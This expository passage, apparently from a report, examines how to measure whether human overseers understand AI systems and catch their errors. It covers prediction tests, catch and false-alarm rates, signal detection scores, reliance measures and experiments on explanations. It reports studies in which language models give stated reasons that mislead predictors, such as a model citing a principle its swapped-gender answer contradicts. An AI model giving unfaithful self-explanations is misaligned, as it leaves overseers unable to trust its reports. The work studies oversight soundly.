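The easiest way to pass a prediction test without understanding the system is to work out the right answer and assume the system will give it too. Suppose the loan officer makes the right decision 90% of the time on her own, the system is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would correctly predict 86% of the system's recommendations (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) on ordinary applications without having seen it work. If the lender chooses test cases so that the system is wrong on half of them, she would predict only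 50% correctly, no better than tossing a coin.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this kind of balancing and became a model for later studies. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural networks. Some of the networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The explained examples were never used as test cases, because an explanation can reveal the output.

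Across 2,166 responses in forward and counterfactual tests, few explanations clearly helped. Before seeing any, the students correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, a technique that lists the features that pushed an output up or down, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on incomes and one on reviews. Combining several techniques produced no clear gain on either. The margins of error were around ten points, so some of the other explanations may have helped a little. Students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate whether they would predict correctly.

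A person can also score well on forward simulation and still misunderstand the system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or a valley at one point in the curve determined the class, and a heatmap was meant to show where to look. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classifications without feedback. Those whose heatmaps were fully correct got 69% right on average, while those whose heatmaps overlapped with the right region by only 70% or 55% did little better than chance. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the rule. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so asking people to explain their predictions is useful too.

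In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the system's output for a case and predicts what the system would do if some detail were different. This tests whether people know which facts matter to the system. The loan officer needs this knowledge to realise that a single misread bank statement could have turned an approval into a rejection. But if most of the changes in the test are trivial, she could pass by always answering that the output would stay the same. Hase and Bansal therefore chose changes that altered the output half the time. Their students scored 63% before seeing explanations. Only explanations that compared the case with a similar known one clearly helped, raising scores by almost ten points.

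### Predicting a language model from its stated reasons

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which an overseer may find easier to use than a list of weighted features. But Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. Counterfactual simulation is a practical check, because if the stated reasons are the real ones, they should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

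Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured understanding by asking 28 volunteers to predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a follow-up, such as one about a sports car. They predicted first without seeing the model's reasons and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An overseer who becomes much more confident but barely more accurate might well be worse off.

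The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without an explanation, often because they assumed the answer would stay the same. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. An employer could therefore make the same official score well or badly by choosing different follow-ups.

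Newer models give more useful reasons, at least to other AI models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about people's health, jobs or finances. Five other AI models predicted the second answer in each pair, with and without the stated reasons for the first. The researchers scored the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

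(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the reasons have removed a quarter of the errors. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% for AI predictors. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained about 5%, though on a different task and with an older model. It is an open question whether people would gain as much as the AI predictors did.

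Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports worse results for unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, which are closer to what an overseer has to catch. The ordinary explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not help AI predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models' confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour were often wrong. A model's stated reasons may therefore be least useful when an overseer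 is trying to catch unusual behaviour or mistakes.

### Knowing where it fails and what it is doing now

Failure prediction means predicting which inputs the system is likely to get wrong. This is closer to an overseer's job than predicting outputs, since the loan officer can already see the recommendation and needs to know whether to doubt it. Few studies test it directly. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) comes close, with a questionnaire about an AI that answers questions about pictures. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the AI correctly recognises shapes, colours or materials. Testing failure prediction would require comparing those ratings with the AI's measured error rate for each of these attributes.

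When failures are rare, scoring an officer's probability estimates barely shows whether she knows where the system fails. In this method, she estimates the probability that each recommendation is wrong, and her score is the average squared difference between her estimates and the outcomes (1 for a wrong recommendation, 0 for a right one), so lower is better. An officer who knows only the overall failure rate and answers 5% every time will average 0.0475. One who knows the exact rates for salaried and self-employed applicants will average about 0.045. Asking officers to compare two applicants, as in the table, separates these two officers much better. But someone could still choose the self-employed applicant because the case looks difficult to a human, without knowing anything about the system. The test should therefore include cases that are easy for people and hard for the system, and the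 reverse.

Situation-awareness probes test whether people know what is happening at a given moment. The method comes from aviation, where the engineer Mica Endsley developed the best-known version for pilots in the 1980s. The experimenter freezes a simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks what the pilot has noticed, what it means and what is about to happen. For the lender, the experimenter might ask whether recommended rejections have risen, whether a change in the applicants explains any rise, and what will happen in the next hour if nobody intervenes. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's records.

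The probes suit people who monitor a running system, such as the team leader in the welfare office, better than people who review one output at a time. They also come closest to measuring one part of what Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access", which is knowing that a system is failing now. But someone who expects a pause can memorise the figures on the screen without knowing what they mean.

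### Does a better score mean a higher catch rate?

None of the six items in the table requires the loan officer to reject a wrong recommendation. She might predict perfectly that the system will turn down a self-employed applicant and still agree with it every time, including when it is wrong. A link between understanding a system and catching its errors is plausible, but it needs evidence.

The best-known evidence against a simple link comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. Its explanation was either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of meals it had classed as similar. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision and were right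 64% of the time with either explanation. This result gives a designer no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

In a separate experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves, and 65 of them also saw explanations. When the recommendation was wrong, those 65 answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% with the ingredient list. The question had two possible answers, so these figures show how often people caught the AI's errors. Self-ratings were no better than predictions as a guide to how well people did this. Participants felt that they understood the AI equally well with either explanation, and most preferred and trusted the ingredient list, even though they caught fewer errors with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

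They suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision can ignore it. When they asked 11 others to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Asking overseers to demonstrate their understanding may therefore make them more careful than they are at work. The experiments compared explanations rather than people, so someone who predicts the AI unusually well might still catch more of its errors than someone who predicts it badly.

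Rismani and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that. They gave 48 people 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the AI assistant, which was set up to include a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half had watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that knowing more about the system may have led people to trust it too much.

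That result should be treated with caution. The task was to spot mistakes in English, and only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. This imbalance could have arisen by chance, but the researchers acknowledge it as a possible limitation. Their pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, and in 22% of those accepted by the others. The longer video also covered how the assistant produced suggestions, which doesn't help people find misspelt words. The experiment gives more reason to doubt quizzes about a system's inner workings than to doubt teaching people where it fails.

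Some evidence from other fields links understanding a system to overseeing it well. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to operate it. Understanding the logic helps a driver judge when the system is likely to need the driver to intervene.

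For the same reason, failure prediction is arguably the measure that matters most. In 1,000 applications to the invented lender, 50 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of those are among the 100 self-employed applicants. If the loan officer has time to recalculate 100 applications by hand, she will find about five errors by picking at random and 20 by picking the self-employed. But people don't necessarily act on such knowledge. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks affected how well participants expected the tool to perform, but didn't significantly affect how much they relied on it.

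This evidence only weakly supports using a test of understanding to certify an overseer. The two most relevant experiments compared groups of laypeople on tasks involving meals and job letters, and neither tested failure prediction or situation awareness. No study seems to have scored working overseers on these measures and then counted how many seeded errors each catches in the same system. Without such a study, an employer who wants to know an overseer's catch rate will have to measure it directly.

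## How should the catching of errors be scored?

The number of rejections is the easiest score for an employer to collect, but it is nearly useless for measuring how many errors an overseer catches. Suppose the invented welfare office has two officials, Marta and Jonas, who review the same 1,000 proposed awards. The AI system got 50 of them wrong, and each official rejects 60.

| | Marta | Jonas |
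|---|---|---|
| Wrong awards rejected | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right awards rejected | 30 of 950 | 55 of 950 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Catch rate, h | 60% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate, f | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Final awards that are right | 95% | 90% |

The last row assumes that rejecting a wrong award always corrects it and that rejecting a right award always makes it wrong. As before, the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs rejected. The failure rate, written p in the formulas below, is 5%.

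### Why the convenient scores mislead

The override rate counts both correct and mistaken rejections. It equals h·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and f is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects. When p is 5%, f has 19 times as much weight as h.

When an official can only approve or reject, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same fault. Marta and Jonas both agree with the system 94% of the time, and an official who approved everything without reading it would reach 100%.

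Accuracy takes account of which decisions were right, but it cannot distinguish Marta from someone who approves everything. Both would get 95% of awards right, even though Marta corrected 30 awards and spoiled 30 others, changing the outcome for 60 claimants. Accuracy also depends on the software. If the provider cut the failure rate to 1%, someone who approved everything would score 99%.

Many researchers report "appropriate reliance", which usually means the share of cases in which a person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. In an approve-or-reject task, this is the same as accuracy. When most advice is right, people can raise this score just by accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the score can mislead. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people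 overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### When review pays

Whether a review is worth having depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Take one proposal at random. The chance that it is wrong and the official rejects it is h·p, and each such rejection saves the cost of a missed error. The chance that it is right and she rejects it anyway is f·(1 − p), and each of those incurs the cost of a wrongful override. Before counting the cost of the review itself, then, review pays when

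h·p·(cost of a missed error) > f·(1 − p)·(cost of a wrongful override)

For Marta, h·p and f·(1 − p) are both 3%, so her review does as much good as harm if a missed error and a wrongful override are equally bad, and more good than harm if a missed error is worse. For Jonas, h·p is 0.5% and f·(1 − p) is 5.5%, so his review does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful override.

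Suppose a missed error costs €1,000 and a wrongful override costs €100, mostly in staff time. Over 1,000 proposals, Marta prevents €30,000 of harm and causes €3,000, a net gain of €27 per proposal. The office should keep her as a reviewer if each check costs less than €27. Jonas prevents €5,000 of harm and causes €5,500, so the office would lose €500 even before paying him.

Dividing both sides by f, p and the cost of a missed error gives a version that is easier to apply:

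h ÷ f > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a wrongful override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a wrongful override do equal harm, an overseer improves results only if her catch rate is more than 19 times her false-alarm rate when the system fails 5% of the time, and more than 99 times when it fails 1% of the time. Marta's ratio is 19. If the provider reduced the system's failure rate to 1% and her own rates stayed the same, she would catch six errors in 1,000 proposals and reject about 31 correct ones, so her review would lower accuracy from 99% to about 96.5%. Improving a system can therefore turn a useful overseer into a net source of mistakes. Marta would still be worth having if a missed error did more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful override, which is plausible when the error leaves a family without money for rent.

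The condition needs a correction when overrides don't reliably fix errors. If Marta correctly replaces only two-thirds of the wrong awards she rejects, the left-hand side shrinks by a third. Someone also has to decide how much staff time, which the office bears, counts against wrong awards, which claimants bear. This is harder than making the correction, and no formula can settle it. The office also has to know p, but its live records seldom show which approved awards were wrong.

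### Skill and readiness to reject

An overseer could raise their catch rate by rejecting everything. A useful score therefore has to measure separately how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones and how ready they are to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory for this. They argue that oversight can't be effective unless people detect errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect either people's skill at detecting errors or their readiness to report them.

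The theory assumes that each proposal gives the official some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong awards produce more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some right awards look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The official rejects whatever exceeds her personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for wrong awards and the average for right ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

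d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For Marta, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(3.2%) is −1.86, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. For Jonas, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(5.8%) is −1.57, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. Someone with a d′ of zero rejects right and wrong awards equally often, as they would by choosing at random. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages, and a higher c means the person wants stronger evidence before rejecting. Marta's c is 0.8 and Jonas's is 1.4.

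The next table keeps Marta's sensitivity at 2.1 and moves only her threshold.

| Marta's criterion, c | Wrong awards caught | Right awards rejected | Final awards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (reluctant to reject) | 20 of 50 | 9 of 950 | 96.1% |
| 0.8 (as above) | 30 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 95.0% |
| 0.2 (quick to reject) | 40 of 50 | 97 of 950 | 89.3% |

Marta is equally skilled in every row, but her catch rate doubles from top to bottom. She is most accurate when she is reluctant to reject. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, the ranking reverses and the office should want her to be quick to reject. An office could therefore meet a rule that required an 80% catch rate and ignored false alarms by sending staff a memo telling them to be more suspicious.

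The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. An official with a low d′ probably needs better files, more time or better training. One with a high d′ and a badly placed threshold may only need to learn how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The formulas for d′ assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which is doubtful when some errors are glaring and others subtle. An official who catches every arithmetic slip but never notices a missing document gets a middling d′ that describes neither ability, so it makes sense to score different kinds of error separately. The formula also fails when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Analysts usually add half a case to each count to avoid this, which can shift the result noticeably in a short test. Despite these limits, researchers have used the method on tasks like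 Marta's. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, reports two online experiments that apply it to people checking information an AI system had extracted.

### Scoring the detection of unfairness

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors. These are much harder to score than a wrong award, which can be identified on its own, because unfairness between groups often shows only across many decisions, as in the job-interview example from Gaube and colleagues. In the welfare office, spotting it would be the team leader's job. He might make only one judgement a month that could be scored, on whether the pattern across that month's 1,000 awards was fair, so he would need years of live work to build up a meaningful catch rate.

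People also disagree about what counts as unfair, according to the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, which points out that only some complaints of unfairness compare one person or group with another. Suppose 50 of 100 part-time workers and 30 of 100 full-time workers qualify for a benefit, and the system approves those 80 people. It has made no mistakes about either group, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. If fairness means equal approval rates, it is unfair, because it approves 50% of part-time workers and only 30% of full-time workers. When a team leader reports this difference, the tester's definition of fairness determines whether the report counts as a caught error or a false alarm. Langer and colleagues accept that someone must choose a standard before scoring can start.

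Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, avoided the problem by setting the standard themselves. Participants learned a rule for deciding, from three performance scores, which employees deserved a raise. They then saw the employees' names, portraits and scores, along with a panel's decisions, and flagged the decisions that might be biased. Any decision that broke the rule counted as a signal, whether it denied a deserved raise or granted an undeserved one. The researchers note that outside the laboratory there is often no agreed rule and no comparison case. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how he treats everyone else.

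In Jakob and colleagues' studies, the harm a decision did to the employee strongly affected people's readiness to call it discrimination but only slightly affected their ability to recognise discrimination. Stereotypes about the typical victim also affected readiness. By analogy, a welfare official might catch more unfair refusals than unfair payments only because she is more willing to flag refusals, and her catch rate alone would make this look like skill. Jakob and colleagues add that earlier research on the subject mostly showed people one or a few scenarios and rarely included fair ones, so it could not separate readiness from ability.

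### What would the person have decided alone?

Neither h nor d′ shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If Marta approves a wrong award, perhaps the system talked her out of the right answer, or perhaps she would have made the same mistake by herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this a major flaw in the usual measures, and an ethical one, since it bears on whether the AI misled a competent person. Their solution is to have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They keep only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculate two proportions:

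- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer.

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no benefit claims, the system gets 20 wrong. On those 20, the official's first answer is right 12 times, and she sticks to it in 9 of those 12, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. On the other 80, her first answer is wrong 10 times, and she accepts the system's correction in 6 of those 10, so her relative AI reliance is 60%.

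The other 78 cases drop out because she and the system agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues say that when all the answers match, nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and that arriving at a right answer after both were wrong is collaboration, not reliance. Excluding these cases is reasonable for studying the AI's influence, but it leaves a serious gap in a test of an overseer, because they include eight errors that she and the system shared. If she approves all eight, her catch rate is nine out of 20, or 45%, and a report giving only her 75% would greatly overstate it.

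Schemmer and colleagues also distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could learn, from random ones, which don't. If all the errors are random, nobody can pick them out. In signal detection terms, d′ is zero and no threshold will help. The best policy is then to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often.

### How good could the decisions have been?

A common ideal is that people should follow the AI if and only if it is right (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). No one can do this reliably when the available information doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the ideal also leads to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI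 too little. Yet researchers who examine the individual cases often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the person followed it too much.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal reasoner who sees each case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to pay off. They use four figures, to which the invented percentages below give values:

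- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person, say 80% right.
- The benchmark is what the ideal reasoner achieves, say 90%.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal reasoner would achieve if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does when the two disagree, say 88%.
- The actual result is what the real person achieves, say 82%.

The person and the AI could have gained ten points over the baseline by working together. The person loses two of the ten by following the AI too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person loses another six by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss (discrimination here means telling cases apart). Only the remaining two are gained. The split resembles the one between criterion and sensitivity, except that it measures how much the mistakes lower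 the score. If the person and the AI are both guessing, for instance, following the AI too often loses no points.

The method changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

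They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal reasoner gained hardly anything from the participants' answers. An employer could make the same calculation before hiring reviewers, because if the ideal reasoner gains nothing, a human choosing between the same answers won't either.

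The benchmark needs the person's unaided answer, which most workplaces never collect, and asking for it first might change how people treat the advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy, though Guo and colleagues' reanalysis gives some reason to reopen the question. The ideal reasoner can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so the benchmark can't measure the value of noticing that both are wrong.

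The benchmark is also hard to calculate. When every case is unique, as with written documents, the researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Their main analysis in effect lets the ideal reasoner know the outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high and could count unforeseeable errors against people. Their conclusions held when they used a more cautious method that groups similar cases. I would expect either method to be unreliable for a test of one official with a few dozen cases.

 

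### No common yardstick

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which considers whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. The same event can get three quite different labels:

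| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

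One view treats "over-reliance" as a failure, while another can count it as a success. The units also differ. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the dominance view uses odds ratios, while Schemmer and colleagues use proportions. Doubling the odds of a right answer could mean going from 50% to 67% or from 1% to 2%, so readers can't compare an odds ratio directly with a catch rate.

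Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, so at least five measured how often people accepted wrong advice but not how often they rejected right advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and Raees and Papangelis do not list d′ among the common measures. Twenty of the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Anyone who wants to compare catch rates across studies will often have to recalculate them from the raw data, where the researchers have published it.

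Nearly all these measures require an output that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. If the welfare office's system drafts a letter containing two mistakes and Marta corrects one, her review counts as neither a catch nor a miss. A tester could list the mistakes in advance and use the share she corrects as a rough catch rate. But a false-alarm rate divides her needless changes by the number of right outputs, and a letter has no natural count of those, so the tester can't calculate that rate or d′. The tester would have to use a cruder measure, such as needless changes per page, and leave out any passage on which competent officials disagree.

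## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

Experiments give limited support to the idea that overseers notice more of an AI system's mistakes when they can see why it proposed something. Explanations often make people accept more of the AI's outputs, including wrong ones. They seem to help people reject a wrong output mainly when they make the output quick to check.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

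Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no benefit claims right. An official accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones, so she decides 78 claims correctly. The provider then adds persuasive reasons to every answer, and she now accepts 95% of the right answers but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones. She decides 82 claims correctly, four more than before, but her catch rate has fallen from 50% to 30%. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success.

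Some early successes of explanations may have come from people agreeing with the AI more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which people did better with an AI system that explained itself. In every case, the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help people correct an AI therefore have to report separately how people do when the AI is wrong.

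### Early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Every group saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to how they had presented the model.

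People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so by the forward-simulation test they understood it best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and those who saw the formula made the worst. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave similar results.

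The researchers suspect information overload. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and among them the gap between people with and without the formula almost disappeared. The note helped, but the formula still gave people no clear advantage, even though it contained the figure that explained the mistake. These experiments measured how far people moved away from the model's price on one or two unusual apartments, so they don't show how often people catch errors.

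Bansal and colleagues' study, part of which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, had 1,626 participants. They judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted telling words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer to an admission question.

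On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted the words that supported its answer. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone, even when a human expert wrote it. On beer reviews and test questions, explanations that supported only the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

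Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlighted words did five percentage points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants were told the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these mistakes led people to rely on the AI less. The difference is based on only eight reviews that the AI got wrong.

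An explanation may also lack the information an overseer needs. Some AI systems learn to depend on an accidental feature of their training data, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with such faults to test whether three kinds of explanation would reveal them. One kind marked influential parts of the input, another measured the model's use of a named concept, and the last listed the training examples that had mattered most. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know which feature to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that marked parts of the input also sometimes indicated a fault in a model that didn't have it.

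This finding is not settled for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations, by comparing those from faulty and sound models, and argues that some may reveal unknown faults. But a benefits official who has only one model may not be able to use a difference that a researcher finds by comparing two.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

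The best case for explanations is that they can make an AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so over-reliance is partly a choice. The experiments supported this. When the task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. A larger bonus for right answers also reduced over-reliance. In another test, people gave up part of their pay to get an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

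A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worth the effort when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that a check would fix the error) × (reward for a right answer) > cost of checking

Suppose someone earns 30 cents for each right answer, thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and expects a check to fix four errors in five. A check is worth 4.8 cents to her. If checking takes effort she values at 8 cents, she will accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation that halves the effort to 4 cents makes checking worthwhile. But if a fluent explanation merely convinces her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, a check is worth 1.2 cents, and she has even less reason to check.

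An explanation might make an AI's answer easier to check while also lowering an overseer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, whether or not that lower estimate is accurate. Over-reliance falls if the first effect is larger and rises if the second is.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) draws a stricter conclusion, that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer. A completed Sudoku is much quicker to check than to produce, but according to Fok, most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which limits how much explanations can help. A doctor, for example, may have no quick way to confirm a diagnosis, however clearly the AI sets out its reasons.

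Benefit decisions fall in between. Say that Marta, the more careful of the two invented officials, has 2,000 minutes a month to review 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. Recalculating an award takes ten minutes, so she can recalculate 200. If she picks them at random, she will find about ten errors. If the system instead cites the payslip and the income figure it used, she can compare the two in two minutes, which gives her time to check every proposal. If 30 of the errors come from misread payslips, she will find all 30.

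Her catch rate has risen from 20% to 60%. But the other 20 errors come from documents the system overlooked, so she can't find them by comparing a payslip with a correctly copied figure. Her random recalculations would have found about four of them. An explanation directs attention to what the system used, so it can make some errors easy to find while leading people away from others. An office that relies on such explanations would do well to keep doing some full recalculations.

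### Written reasons from language models

A language model's explanation could make its answer easier to check or just more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

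Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on when radiologists followed the AI don't clearly support this.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when it was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong |
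|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

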